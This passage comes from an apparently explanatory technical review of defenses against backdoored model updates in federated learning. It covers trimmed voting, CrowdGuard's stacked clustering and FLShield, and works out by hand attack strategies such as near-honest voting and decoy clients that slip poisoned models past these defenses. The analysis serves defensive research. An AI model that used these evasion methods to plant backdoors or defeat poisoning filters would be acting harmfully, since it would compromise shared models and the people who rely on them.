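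In the running example, nine of the 20 clients are malicious, so trimming leaves only two votes. The server accepts a model with at least 11 accept votes, rejects one with at most nine, and flips a coin if there are exactly ten. This is majority voting with random tie-breaking, and its regret at ε = 5% is 27.5%.

The server also needs to know k. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and ε = 10%. A server that trims only two votes from each side can be wrong 22.5% of the time, while one that trims six can be wrong 16% of the time, so overestimating k is safer. Guo and Kong prove that regret grows roughly linearly with the error in the server's estimate of k. Their printed formula has a sign reversed and would give a negative regret for trimming two, so the figures here come from counting the votes directly.

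### Squared loss and richer reports

Squared loss penalizes confident wrong answers more heavily relative to cautious ones, so the best output is less extreme than under absolute loss. It is constant up to k accept votes, rises linearly until n − k, then stays constant. In the balanced case, it runs from R to 1 − R, where R is the regret under absolute loss. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, and ε = 10%, the output runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and 11 accept votes give 0.56, compared with 0.58 under absolute loss.

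Guo and Kong state that this rule is optimal for malicious shares up to p/(1 + p), or 47.4% at p = 0.9. This limit seems too high, because their proof requires that the output never fall as accept votes increase, and under their formula it does fall when the malicious share is above 1 − 1/(2p), or 44.4% at p = 0.9.

Unlike the truncated mean, the squared-loss rule requires the server to know the honest accuracy and the share of poisoned models. Without either, Guo and Kong show that the server can do no better than always answering 1/2, even if nobody lies. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) reports the same result for two honest forecasters with arbitrarily correlated information. The best guaranteed regret is 0.25, compared with about 0.0226 when their information is independent given the truth.

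The guarantees also fail if clients report probabilities and differ in what they know. Suppose one honest client is certain that a model is poisoned, while the other honest clients have no idea and report 50%. A malicious client can then report certainty that the model is clean. The server would receive the same set of reports if the model were clean and the malicious client claimed it was poisoned, so it can only guess, however many honest clients there are. With m possible answers, this takes m − 1 malicious clients. More generally, Guo and Kong show that the server is safe only if no k reports could greatly change the benchmark's answer.

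### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Guo and Kong tested their rules on image classifiers. They trained 100 models, each on 20,000 images drawn at random from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, to classify whether a picture belonged to one particular class, such as cats. They then added malicious voters, which voted either against the majority of the honest models or at random.

Under squared loss, when the malicious voters opposed the majority, the piecewise linear rule had lower regret than plain averaging and slightly lower regret than majority voting. When the malicious voters were few and answered at random, plain averaging did better than the piecewise linear rule, which was too cautious. For yes-or-no answers, the random truncated rule and majority voting were both right about 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a single model trained on all the data. Following one randomly chosen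 voter without trimming did poorly, especially with many malicious voters.

Guo and Kong attribute the good performance of majority voting to the high accuracy of the individual models, about 85% to 90%. The data probably helped too, because all the models learned from random samples of the same images, and any two shared about 8,000 on average. This makes the models equally accurate, as the theory requires, and keeps any group of them from having systematic errors of its own. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about clients with uneven data. If the test images were spread evenly over the ten classes, always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, which makes the 96% less impressive than it sounds.

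### Is random acceptance tolerable?

The random rule has the better worst-case guarantee, but it performs worse whenever the worst case does not occur. The next table gives the chance that a poisoned model passes a vote of 16 honest and four malicious clients at ε = 10%. The middle row uses the same beta distribution as the earlier comparison of independent and correlated errors.

| Honest mistakes | Majority vote | Random vote after trimming |
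|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3% | 13.3% |
| Correlation of 0.22 | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| Worst possible pattern | 26.7% | 13.3% |

Majority voting is better in the first two rows. It does worse only if the honest clients' mistakes come in groups of six, just enough to produce a tie. Attackers can choose a backdoor that exploits weaknesses the honest clients share, but they would need precise knowledge of those clients' data to come close to that pattern.

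A 13.3% chance of acceptance is hard to tolerate when one accepted model can plant a backdoor. If each of the four malicious clients submits a poisoned model and the outcomes are independent, at least one is accepted in 44% of rounds. The server cannot remove the randomness and keep the guarantee, because rounding the truncated mean to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives majority voting again. It could instead give a model with an output of 7/12 only 7/12 of its normal weight in the average, but an attacker could compensate with a larger update unless the server limits update size.

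Random decisions are also hard for clients to check. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) notes that a voter on the losing side has to trust that the draw was fair. The paper proposes that voters instead submit integers that together determine whose vote counts. But a malicious client who sees the other integers first can take control by choosing a suitable one.

If correlation is moderate, a server may gain more from setting its quorum well than from accounting for the correlation. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), choosing the threshold as if errors were independent reduced the loss by 12.9% compared with majority voting. Accounting for correlations raised the reduction only to 15.7%.

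The assumption that clients are equally accurate is also doubtful. If only the three clients that hold pictures of cars can detect a backdoor, a server with k = 4 discards their three rejections and is certain to accept the model. A majority vote would also overrule them.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A server could follow the most accurate client instead of the majority, but it would first have to estimate each client's accuracy.

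### Sending probabilities instead of bits

Clients could also report how confident they are. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that asks clients to classify an input with their own trained models. Each client returns a probability for every class, and fewer than half of the clients may send false ones. For each class, the server can drop the k highest and k lowest probabilities and average the rest. It chooses the class with the highest average. If there are two classes and every client reports only 0 or 1, this is majority voting.

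Even an accurate estimate of the honest average can lead to the wrong decision when the two leading classes are close, for example at 50% and 49%. Dhasade and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee that depends on the margin between these classes and on σ, a measure of how much the clients' true answers differ. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, their formula guarantees the same decision as the honest average if the margin is at least about 5.6σ.

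That condition is strict. Suppose the true answers are all 0 or 1, and 16 of the 17 clients agree. The margin is 0.88 and 5.6σ is 1.32, so the formula guarantees nothing. Yet four liars could only change the count from 16–1 to 12–5, which would leave the decision unchanged. The guarantee is more useful when clients send moderate probabilities that are close together.

In experiments with uneven data, trimming alone helped little against the strongest attacks. Dhasade and colleagues did much better with DeepSet-TM, a neural network that combines the clients' answers. They trained it on simulated attacks and added trimming at inference. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks, again with four malicious clients out of 17. CIFAR-100 contains images in 100 classes, and AG-News contains news articles.

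| Dataset | Plain average | Trimmed mean | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6% | 27.2% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News | 54.9% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

A trained network can learn which combinations of honest answers are common, which is part of the information available to Guo and Kong's benchmark but not to their server. But the network needs examples with known answers, so Dhasade and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for the server. To use the same method for votes on submitted models, a server would need many past votes on models known to be clean or poisoned.

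## Clustering whole vote vectors

When clients vote on 20 models at once, the server can see which clients answer alike across all the models, as well as the vote count for each one. Clients that coordinate their lies give similar answers, and so do honest clients that judge well. CrowdGuard's server uses these patterns to sort the vote vectors into two groups. It then discards the smaller group and adopts the most common remaining vector as its decision on every model. Carney and colleagues' FIDELIS instead counts the votes on each model separately.

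### Distance and clusters

The simplest distance between two vote vectors, the Hamming distance, is the number of models on which the clients disagree. Clients that send (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) disagree on the second and fourth models, so their Hamming distance is 2. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the square root of the Hamming distance, here about 1.41, because each disagreement adds 1 to the sum of squared differences. By either measure, two different vectors are at least 1 apart.

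Clustering sorts points into groups so that nearby points end up together. Agglomerative clustering starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the desired number remains. This requires a definition of distance between clusters with several members, such as the average distance between their points. Rieger and colleagues do not say which definition they use, but the common ones give the same clusters in the running example.

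DBSCAN, another standard method, does not require the number of clusters in advance. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and other points join a cluster if they lie within the radius of one of its core points. DBSCAN treats the rest as noise.

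### How clients judge the models

Each CrowdGuard client looks for backdoors in a model's inner layers by running its own images through the shared model and every submitted model and recording the output of each layer. It measures how much each submitted model's outputs differ from the shared model's, in both direction and total distance. It then divides each measurement by the same measurement for its own model, which it trusts. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces the results to one number per model.

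If all the models are clean, these numbers should be spread similarly above and below their median. The client tests for differences in mean, variance and overall distribution, and looks for outliers. If it finds a significant result, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as suspicious and tests the rest again. It stops when it finds no more significant results or has removed nearly half of the models. Each client accepts its own model without testing it, so a poisoned model always gets at least one vote.

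### Stacked clustering step by step

Rieger and colleagues call their rule for combining the votes stacked clustering. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It arranges the votes in a table with one row per client and one column per model.
2. It uses agglomerative clustering to sort the rows into exactly two clusters.
3. It keeps the larger cluster, on the assumption that most clients are honest.
4. It runs DBSCAN on the remaining rows, with a radius of 0.5 and a minimum size of 1.
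5. It goes through the resulting groups and remembers the vote vector of the largest one so far. A later group replaces it only if it is strictly larger.
6. It applies the final vector to all the models.

DBSCAN's minimum size of 1 makes every row a core point, so there is no noise. Different rows are at least 1 apart, so the radius of 0.5 connects only identical rows. Each group therefore consists of copies of one vote vector, and the server picks the vector with the most copies. The winner does not need a majority, although Rieger and colleagues describe this as plain majority voting. Three identical rows are enough if no other vector occurs more than twice.

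If honest clients never err, stacked clustering withstands any attack by a minority. The honest rows are identical, so clustering keeps them together. They are also more than half of the rows, so their cluster is the larger one and their vector is the most common. But item-by-item majority is also always right in this case, so stacked clustering can outperform it only when honest clients make mistakes.

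The server splits the rows into two clusters even when there is no reason to. Suppose only one of 20 clients is malicious. It submits a poisoned model and votes to accept every model, while three honest clients wrongly reject the same two clean models. The malicious client differs from the 16 accurate clients on only one model, while the three mistaken clients differ from them on two, so the server keeps the malicious client and discards the three. This does no harm here, since the 16 accurate clients still outvote the malicious one. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) clusters the submitted models instead of the votes. Its basic method has the same problem, so it adds a test of whether to split at all.

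### Two attacks worked by hand

Suppose that in the running example the nine malicious clients accept everything, and one of the eleven honest clients overlooks one poisoned model.

| Clients | Clean models | Poisoned models | Disagreements with the correct vector | Disagreements with the liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 honest | accept 11 | reject 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 honest | accept 11 | reject 8, accept 1 | 1 | 8 |
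| 9 malicious | accept 11 | accept 9 | 9 | 0 |

Agglomerative clustering first merges identical rows, which leaves clusters of ten, nine and one. The client that made the mistake is much closer to the ten than to the nine, so it joins the ten, and the server discards the nine liars. The correct vector occurs ten times among the remaining eleven rows, so the server rejects all nine poisoned models. Item-by-item majority would have accepted the poisoned model that the mistaken client overlooked, because the vote on it was tied.

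If the malicious clients instead invert every vote, rejecting all clean models and accepting all poisoned ones, they disagree with the accurate honest clients on all 20 models and with the mistaken honest client on 19. The clusters and the result are the same as before.

Malicious clients distort a simple vote count most by inverting every vote, but this also makes them easiest to recognize. An honest client's vote vector would be closer to theirs than to the correct one only if the client were wrong on more than half of the 20 models. If the malicious clients instead accept every model, an honest client's vector is closer to theirs once the client accepts five of the nine poisoned models.

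### Five rules in five scenarios

Rieger and colleagues compared stacked clustering with four simpler rules. Two of these each use one half of stacked clustering: agglomerative clustering alone, and DBSCAN alone on all the votes. The other two are item-by-item majority and K-means, which divides points among a fixed number of clusters so that each point lies close to its cluster's center.

K-means only produces clusters, so the server needs a rule for accepting models based on the votes in the larger cluster. In this comparison, the server accepted a model if at least one client in that cluster accepted it. Rieger and colleagues state this rule only for K-means, but the results for agglomerative clustering fit it too.

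They altered some of the votes from their default experiment. The table shows the share of poisoned models that the server rejected. All five rules accepted every clean model in every scenario.

| Scenario | Majority | K-means | Agglomerative alone | DBSCAN alone | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default votes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liars accept everything, one honest client misses one poisoned model | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
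| Liars accept everything, two honest clients miss one poisoned model each | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Default votes, but two clients reject the same clean model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Some liars accept everything, the others reject everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When a client misses a poisoned model, the vote on that model ties and majority voting accepts it. The server therefore rejects only eight of the nine poisoned models when one client makes a mistake. When two clients each make one, it rejects seven, so they must have missed different models.

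K-means and agglomerative clustering have the same scores for a different reason. They correctly set the nine liars aside, and the remaining clients vote 10 to 1 to reject the missed model. But the acceptance rule lets a model in if at least one client accepts it.

DBSCAN alone picks the most common of all 20 vectors. With one honest mistake, the correct vector wins by ten copies to nine. With two, it has nine copies, as many as the liars' vector. The score of 0% shows that the tie went to the liars, so the server accepted everything. The two false alarms on a clean model have the same effect, because they also leave only nine correct copies. (This assumes that the malicious clients accept everything in the default votes too, which fits the reported scores.)

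In the last scenario, five liars accept everything and four reject everything. The honest clients disagree with the accepting liars on nine models and with the rejecting ones on at least eleven. When the server has to form two clusters, it therefore groups the accepting liars with the honest clients. Under the acceptance rule, five liars in a cluster of 16 are enough to get every poisoned model accepted. Stacked clustering forms the same cluster but then picks the correct vector, which appears eleven times, while the liars' vector appears five times.

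So the scores of K-means and agglomerative clustering reflect the acceptance rule more than the clusters. If the server took an item-by-item majority within the larger cluster, it would reject all the poisoned models in all five scenarios. The votes would be 10 to 1 on a missed model and 11 to 5 on each poisoned model in the split attack. Rieger and colleagues did not test this combination, so their comparison supports discarding the smaller cluster but does not show that taking the most common vector is the best way to use the larger one.

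They chose the most common vector partly to handle malicious clients that vote almost like honest ones, but none of the five scenarios includes such clients. *Defending the Edge* (2025) warns of the same weakness in defenses that cluster models, which fail when attackers place malicious models inside the honest cluster.

### How much honest error stacked clustering can bear

An honest client sends the correct vector only if it judges every model correctly. In the running example, each client tests 19 models. If it misjudges each one independently with probability ε = 5%, it gets all 19 right with probability 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38%, so on average about four of the eleven honest clients send the correct vector. At ε = 10%, the average falls to about 1.5.

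The next table shows estimates of how often the server gets all 20 decisions right when the liars accept everything. The estimates for the two rules that use clusters assume that the server separates the honest clients from the liars, which nearly always happens at these error rates. Stacked clustering counts as successful when the correct vector has more copies than any other.

| Rule | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
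|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item majority of all 20 clients | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
| Stacked clustering | about 90% | about 40% |
| Larger cluster, then item-by-item majority | over 99% | over 99% |

Stacked clustering is far better than a simple majority because the server no longer counts the liars' votes. It does worse than taking an item-by-item majority within the larger cluster, because one mistake makes a client's whole vector wrong even if its other 19 answers are correct. The item-by-item majority still uses those 19 answers, and it goes wrong only if about half of the honest clients misjudge the same model.

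A server that relies on the most common vector needs clients whose error rate falls as the number of models grows. With 100 clients, each one tests 99 models, and at an error rate of ε = 5% it gets them all right only 0.6% of the time. Among 51 honest clients, fewer than one would send the correct vector on average. At ε = 1%, about 19 would. A majority vote within the cluster, by contrast, becomes more reliable with more clients.

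### When honest clients miss the same backdoor

These estimates assume that an honest client's mistakes are scattered across different models. That is doubtful when the malicious clients all plant the same backdoor, as they do in the default experiment. A client whose images don't reveal the backdoor in one poisoned model may also miss it in the other eight. An honest client that misses all nine sends the same vector as a malicious client that votes to accept every model.

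One such client makes the two clusters equal in size, and the result depends on how the software breaks the tie. With two such clients, eleven rows contain only accept votes and nine are correct, so the server discards the correct rows and accepts all the poisoned models. Taking the majority vote on each model separately is no better, since one such client ties the vote on every poisoned model.

Clustering can even make the server accept every poisoned model when a simple majority would reject some of them. Suppose five honest clients overlook the same five of the nine poisoned models, and the other six honest clients make no mistakes. The five disagree with the accurate clients on five models but with the malicious clients on only four, so clustering puts them with the malicious clients. This cluster has 14 members, nine of which accept everything, so the server accepts all nine poisoned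 models. A simple majority would reject the four models that every honest client recognized as poisoned, by 11 votes to 9.

In the comparison of five rules, an honest client misses at most one poisoned model, and at most two honest clients make a mistake. The scenarios therefore do not test what happens when many honest clients miss the same poisoned models.

### CrowdGuard's detection results

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard rejected every poisoned model and accepted every clean one in nearly all of their experiments. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and gave each client 2,560 images. They raised the malicious share in steps from 5% to 45% with 20 clients, and went up to 49% with 100 clients.

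The CrowdGuard experiments also varied the type of backdoor, the share of poisoned training images and how unevenly the data was distributed. In one experiment, each of ten clients held pictures of a different class, and CrowdGuard still identified all four malicious ones. In another, all 20 clients were honest and 40% of them had the same main class. CrowdGuard rejected none of their models.

Without a defense, the shared model in the default experiment gave the attacker's chosen output on 80% of the inputs with the trigger. CrowdGuard reduced this to 0%, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 62%, the same as without an attack. Auror, an earlier defense, clusters the parameters of the submitted models and discards the smaller cluster. It accepted all nine poisoned models, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to the uneven data. Clustering votes is attractive mainly because honest clients'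 verdicts can agree even when their models differ.

The one exception was the first training round, when the shared model still had random parameters; detection was perfect from the next round on. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted all the models in the first round, but the poisoned ones had no noticeable effect and the backdoor never worked. The paper's table lists a 100% true-positive rate and a 0% true-negative rate, which would mean CrowdGuard rejected them all. The text is more plausible because it also explains why accepting the poisoned models did no harm.

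These results are mainly evidence that the clients judged the models well. With the default votes, all five rules scored 100%, so the choice of rule made no difference. The experiment with 100 clients also suggests that mistakes by honest clients were very rare, or at least concentrated in a few of them, because otherwise the correct vector could hardly have been the most common. Rieger and colleagues also write that honest clients seldom vote wrongly. It is unclear whether that would hold for larger models or other kinds of data, such as medical scans or text.

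### Released code and independent tests

Rieger and colleagues have published their code and say in their conference slides that CrowdGuard is part of OpenFL, an open-source framework for federated learning. OpenFL's *Releases* lists it under community research in version 1.6, as an example contributed by Rieger. At the time, the programming interface used for the example could only simulate a federation on one machine. The example makes CrowdGuard easier to try, but it is not evidence that institutions use the method in practice.

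Independent tests appear to be scarce. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) counted how many of a set of attack papers had tested each defense that had public code and was published at a leading conference. The four most common were Krum (eight papers), FoolsGold (six), Bulyan (four) and Multi-Krum (four). All four work on the submitted updates and do not ask clients to vote, so attack papers that test only these defenses provide little evidence about voting.

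CrowdGuard has not yet been tested against the distributed backdoor attack, a common attack in which each malicious client trains its model on a different piece of the trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 23 papers on federated learning, of which 15 ran this attack and eight, including CrowdGuard's, did not. Rieger and colleagues did test a similar attack, with two different backdoors in the same round.

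The effect of a split trigger on the votes is hard to predict. If each piece leaves traces on different images, honest clients may overlook different models, and their mistakes would be scattered. Stacked clustering handles a few such mistakes well, but if there were many, the correct vote vector would not appear several times. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, defenses on the server filtered out split and complete triggers about equally well, so splitting may not make much difference. But those defenses examine the updates directly, and the experiments did not include CrowdGuard or any other vote among clients.

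## When malicious clients vote almost honestly

Malicious clients that accept everything or invert every vote are easy to tell apart from honest ones. A more careful attacker can use near-honest voting, in which its clients vote like accurate honest clients except on the few models that matter to the attacker. In the running example, the nine malicious clients could reject eight of the nine poisoned models and accept the ninth. An attacker could also use this tactic to keep out a rival's clean model.

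Rieger and colleagues expect the second step of stacked clustering to handle both near-honest voters and small mistakes by honest clients. It can handle either one alone. If honest clients make no mistakes, the correct vector beats the near-honest one by eleven copies to nine. The published comparison covers a few mistakes by honest clients alongside malicious clients whose votes are obviously false. Their tests do not combine near-honest voters with mistakes by honest clients, so the results below for that case come from counting votes, not from experiments.

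### How mistakes split the honest vote

The nine malicious clients can all send the same vector, while honest clients that make different mistakes send different vectors. If three of the eleven honest clients each make one mistake, each on a different model, only eight clients send the correct vector. The server then adopts the attackers' vector, even if all eleven honest clients rejected the model that the attackers wanted accepted.

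Let π be the probability that an honest client judges every item correctly. If it misjudges each of m items independently with probability ε, then π = (1 − ε)^m. When all the malicious clients send the same near-honest vector and survive the first clustering, a share α of the voters sends that vector and an average share of (1 − α)π sends the correct one. The correct vector is therefore more common, on average, if α < (1 − α)π, or

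α < π/(1 + π).

With 20 items and ε = 5%, π is about 36% and the malicious share must be below 26%. Item-by-item majority can withstand 47% at the same error rate. With 100 items and ε = 1%, the limits are 27% and 49.5%. (CrowdGuard's clients do not test their own models, so m is one less than the number of models, which raises the limit by a percentage point at most.)

The next table gives the honest error rate that each rule can bear on average.

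| Malicious share | Item-by-item majority | Most common vector, 20 items | Most common vector, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| 45% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

For small ε, π is close to e^(−mε), so it depends almost entirely on mε, the average number of mistakes in a client's whole list. This average must stay below ln((1 − α)/α). When 45% of clients are malicious, the limit is 0.2 mistakes per client, however long the list is.

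This makes adding clients harmful in a system like CrowdGuard, where each new client also adds a model to judge. At ε = 1%, the most common vector withstands a malicious share of 45% with 20 clients, 27% with 100 and 12% with 200, while the limit for item-by-item majority stays at 49.5%. Adding voters without adding models would not lower the limit for the most common vector.

The formula for π assumes that a client's mistakes are independent. If a few honest clients make most of the mistakes, more honest clients send a perfect vector, and the rule can tolerate a higher average error rate. The condition α < π/(1 + π) still applies, where π is the share of honest clients that make no mistakes.

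### Whether the first clustering removes them

Malicious clients that vote almost honestly can succeed only if the first step keeps their vectors. The linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between clusters, determines which vectors that step discards.

Ward linkage merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the members and their cluster centers. For clusters of a and b members whose centers are a distance d apart, the increase is

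ab/(a + b) · d².

Suppose nine near-honest clients differ from eleven accurate honest ones on a single model. Merging the two groups adds 99/20 = 4.95 to the within-cluster sum of squares, while adding an honest client with e mistakes to ten accurate ones adds 10e/11. Ward clustering therefore attaches honest clients with up to five mistakes before it would merge the two groups. The near-honest group is left as the smaller cluster, so the server discards it and the attack fails.

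Average linkage ignores cluster size. The near-honest group is at distance 1 from the correct vector, while an honest client with two mistakes is at distance √2 ≈ 1.41, so the server discards that honest client and keeps the attackers. At ε = 5%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the eleven honest clients makes two or more mistakes.

The attackers can also defeat Ward by using one of their nine clients as a decoy. Eight vote almost honestly, and the ninth rejects enough clean models to be the last client merged, which takes about six wrong votes. The server's only cut then removes the decoy and leaves the eight near-honest voters with the eleven honest ones. If four honest clients make any mistake, the attackers win by eight copies to seven. If three do, the result is a tie, which goes to whichever group the server processes first. An honest client whose only mistake is to overlook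 the attackers' chosen model sends the attackers' vector, which adds a copy to their count and takes one from the honest count. Two such clients are enough for the attackers to win 10 to 9.

A decoy can even protect voters whose votes are not very close to honest. The other eight can accept up to three poisoned models under Ward linkage and still avoid the cut. Under average linkage, they can accept all nine poisoned models if the decoy rejects every clean model and accepts four of the poisoned ones.

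Rieger and colleagues did not name the linkage they used, and Ward is only a reasonable guess. The best clue is that they programmed their experiments in Python, where scikit-learn is a widely used machine-learning library. scikit-learn's *Clustering* lists Ward separately from agglomerative clustering with other linkages. A description of scikit-learn's parameters on OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning experiments, gives Ward as the default, although for a related tool that clusters features instead of clients. With a decoy, the near-honest voters survive under both Ward and average linkage.

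In CrowdGuard, each client automatically accepts its own model, so nine malicious clients that each submit a poisoned model cannot all send the same vector accepting only one of the poisoned models. They can get around this by having eight of the nine submit clean models. All nine, or eight if one acts as a decoy, can then accept every model, which is a near-honest vote when only one model is poisoned.

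### Which rule suits which error rate

The table compares three rules when honest clients err independently. For item-by-item majority, it gives the chance that the server accepts at least one poisoned model when the malicious clients vote for all of theirs. For the other two rules, it gives the chance that malicious clients who vote almost honestly, with one decoy, get a single chosen model accepted. Ties count as successes for the attackers.

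| Malicious clients | ε | Majority of all 20 clients | Most common vector after the cut | Majority after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.3% | below 0.01% |
| 9 of 20 | 1% | 63% | 32% | 0.5% |
| 9 of 20 | 5% | 99% | over 99% | 10% |
| 6 of 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 60% | 0.04% |

Choosing the most common vector works well when honest clients rarely make mistakes. At ε = 0.1%, the malicious clients are sure to win only if four honest clients make a mistake in the same round, which almost never happens. Majority voting among all 20 clients is more fragile when nine are malicious, because one honest client's mistake can tie a vote.

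A simple majority becomes more reliable than the most common vector when there are fewer attackers and honest mistakes are common. With six malicious clients and ε = 5%, it takes four honest mistakes on the same model to mislead a simple majority. The most common vector is more sensitive to mistakes because a single mistake on any model makes a client's whole vector incorrect, and on average only about five of the fourteen honest clients send a perfect vector.

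The number of clients matters as much as the error rate. With 20 clients and ε = 1%, choosing the most common vector works better than a simple majority, as the second row shows. With 100 clients, 45 of them malicious, a simple majority accepts at least one poisoned model in only about 1% of rounds. Near-honest attackers would practically always defeat the most-common-vector rule, because about 20 honest clients would send the correct vector while 44 attackers would send the same incorrect one.

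Choosing the most common vector is therefore best when lists are short and clients rarely make any mistake. Taking the majority vote on each item is better when lists are long or mistakes are frequent and scattered, as long as the malicious share is well below the limit of 1 − 1/(2p).

### Using the remaining votes better

The simplest improvement, shown in the last column of the table, is to take an item-by-item majority within the larger cluster. Once the decoy is removed, that cluster has eight near-honest voters and eleven honest ones, so the attackers' chosen model is accepted only if at least two honest clients misjudge it. If the attackers vote for three poisoned models, the most that Ward lets through here, their chance of getting at least one accepted at ε = 5% rises from 10% to 28%.

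This improvement is smaller if the cut removes an honest client instead of a decoy, as it often would under average linkage. Nine near-honest voters then face ten honest ones, so a single honest client's mistake on the chosen model is enough to flip the majority. At ε = 5%, such a mistake occurs in somewhat less than 40% of rounds, because the discarded client is one of the less accurate honest ones.

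The server could also choose the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to all the others, counting each disagreement as 1. With eight near-honest voters left, the correct vector has a smaller total distance than the attackers' vector unless two honest clients overlook the model the attackers chose, which is the same condition as for a majority. But this only works if at least one honest client submits the correct vector. At ε = 5%, that is nearly certain with 20 models, but with 100 clients and 100 models, usually none does. The attackers' vector may then have the smallest total distance, because it contains only the one error they intended. The server can avoid this by considering all possible vectors, of which the item-by-item majority has the smallest total distance to the votes.

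Widening the DBSCAN matching radius from 0.5 to slightly above 1 is less promising. It would also connect vectors that differ on one model, so honest clients with one mistake would support the correct vector again. But a near-honest vector with one wrong vote would join the same group, and groups could grow through chains of vectors that each differ from the next on one model.

The server would then need a new way to get one answer from a group whose vectors differ. The published algorithm uses the vector of the group's first member, which is harmless when all the vectors are identical, but in a mixed group the decision would depend on the order of the clients. The attackers could also vote to accept two poisoned models to stay outside the wider radius. At ε = 5%, an average of 8.3 honest clients make at most one mistake, barely more than the eight attackers.

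A third possibility is to make the server less likely to waste its first cut on a single decoy. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, a defense that clusters features of the submitted updates instead of votes. It accepts a split only if both clusters have at least two members and one center is at least 1.5 times as far from a historical reference point as the other. Applied to votes, the two-member minimum would prevent the server from cutting only a decoy. But if the server rejects the split and keeps every client, it also keeps the malicious clients that vote almost honestly.

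To remove the eight attackers, the server would have to set the decoy aside and cluster the remaining votes again. With Ward's method, the second cut would usually separate the attackers from the eleven honest clients. The server would also need a stopping rule, since a third cut would start removing honest clients.

### Honest clients with rare data

Discarding the smaller cluster can also backfire when no client makes scattered mistakes. Suppose three of the eleven honest clients have unusual data and all reject the same five clean models. The other eight honest clients vote correctly on every model, and so do the nine malicious clients, except that they all accept one particular poisoned model.

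The three unusual clients disagree with the accurate clients on five models, while the attackers disagree with them on only one, so both Ward and average linkage group the attackers with the eight accurate clients. The server discards the three unusual clients and then chooses the attackers' vote vector, which has nine copies against eight for the accurate clients' vector. Taking a majority on each model within the larger cluster would also accept the poisoned model, by 9 votes to 8. A simple majority of all 20 clients would reject the poisoned model by 11 votes to 9, because the three unusual clients judged it correctly, and would accept the five clean models, which receive only three rejections each.

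Such clients may also be the only ones able to recognize a particular backdoor. Clustering can remove their warnings before the server counts them, although a simple majority would overrule them too. Stacked clustering leaves the decision on these clients' models to clients with different data, rather than removing the models directly.

Defenses that cluster model updates have a similar problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that forcing updates into two clusters can discard honest ones when nobody attacks. Their server knows at least two honest clients and uses the distance between their updates to set the radius for density-based clustering. A trained generator then adds artificial points at the edge of the honest cluster to connect it to honest outliers, and the server clusters again.

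A similar method might let the server keep honest clients with unusual vote vectors. But it would not remove malicious clients that vote almost honestly, because they are closer to the correct vector than many honest clients are. It also requires the server to know some honest clients in advance.

### Graded reports instead of bits

A client that reports a number can express a small doubt without changing its verdict, and a small error in that number does not spoil its whole report. FLShield, the defense by Kabir and colleagues, uses such reports. Its validators, the clients that judge models, measure how much a model improves on the previous shared model for each class of images. For class i, the score is

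average of [loss of the previous model − loss of the new model] over the validator's images of class i.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct class, so a positive score means the new model is better. A validator reports one score per class for every model it tests.

In FLShield, validators test models that blend several clients' updates. In one version, the server groups similar updates and averages each group. In the other, it makes one blend per client, 25% from that client's update and 75% from others that point in a similar direction. Blending makes it harder for a validator to reconstruct another client's data, and Kabir and colleagues found that it also makes honest reports more alike. The defense failed when validators tested unblended models.

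The server then processes the reports in four steps:

1. It estimates missing scores, since validators with too few images of a class leave that class blank.
2. It removes reports that are statistical outliers.
3. It averages the remaining scores for each model and class.
4. It ranks the models by their worst class score and keeps the top half.

Ranking by the worst class helps against attacks that damage only one class. When the server used the average over all classes instead, it caught fewer poisoned models.

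Kabir and colleagues tested near-honest voting with graded scores on CIFAR-10. The malicious validators computed true scores, then changed them as little as they could to lift poisoned models into the top half and escape the outlier filter. Both versions of FLShield still caught every poisoned update in a label-flipping attack, which trains the model to mistake cars for trucks.

Against a distributed backdoor, the version with one blend per client also caught all the poisoned updates. In the version with groups, the share of poisoned updates caught and the share of clean updates kept both fell from 100% to 90%. The backdoor worked on only 2.5% of the inputs with the trigger, compared with 1.7% when validators reported honestly.

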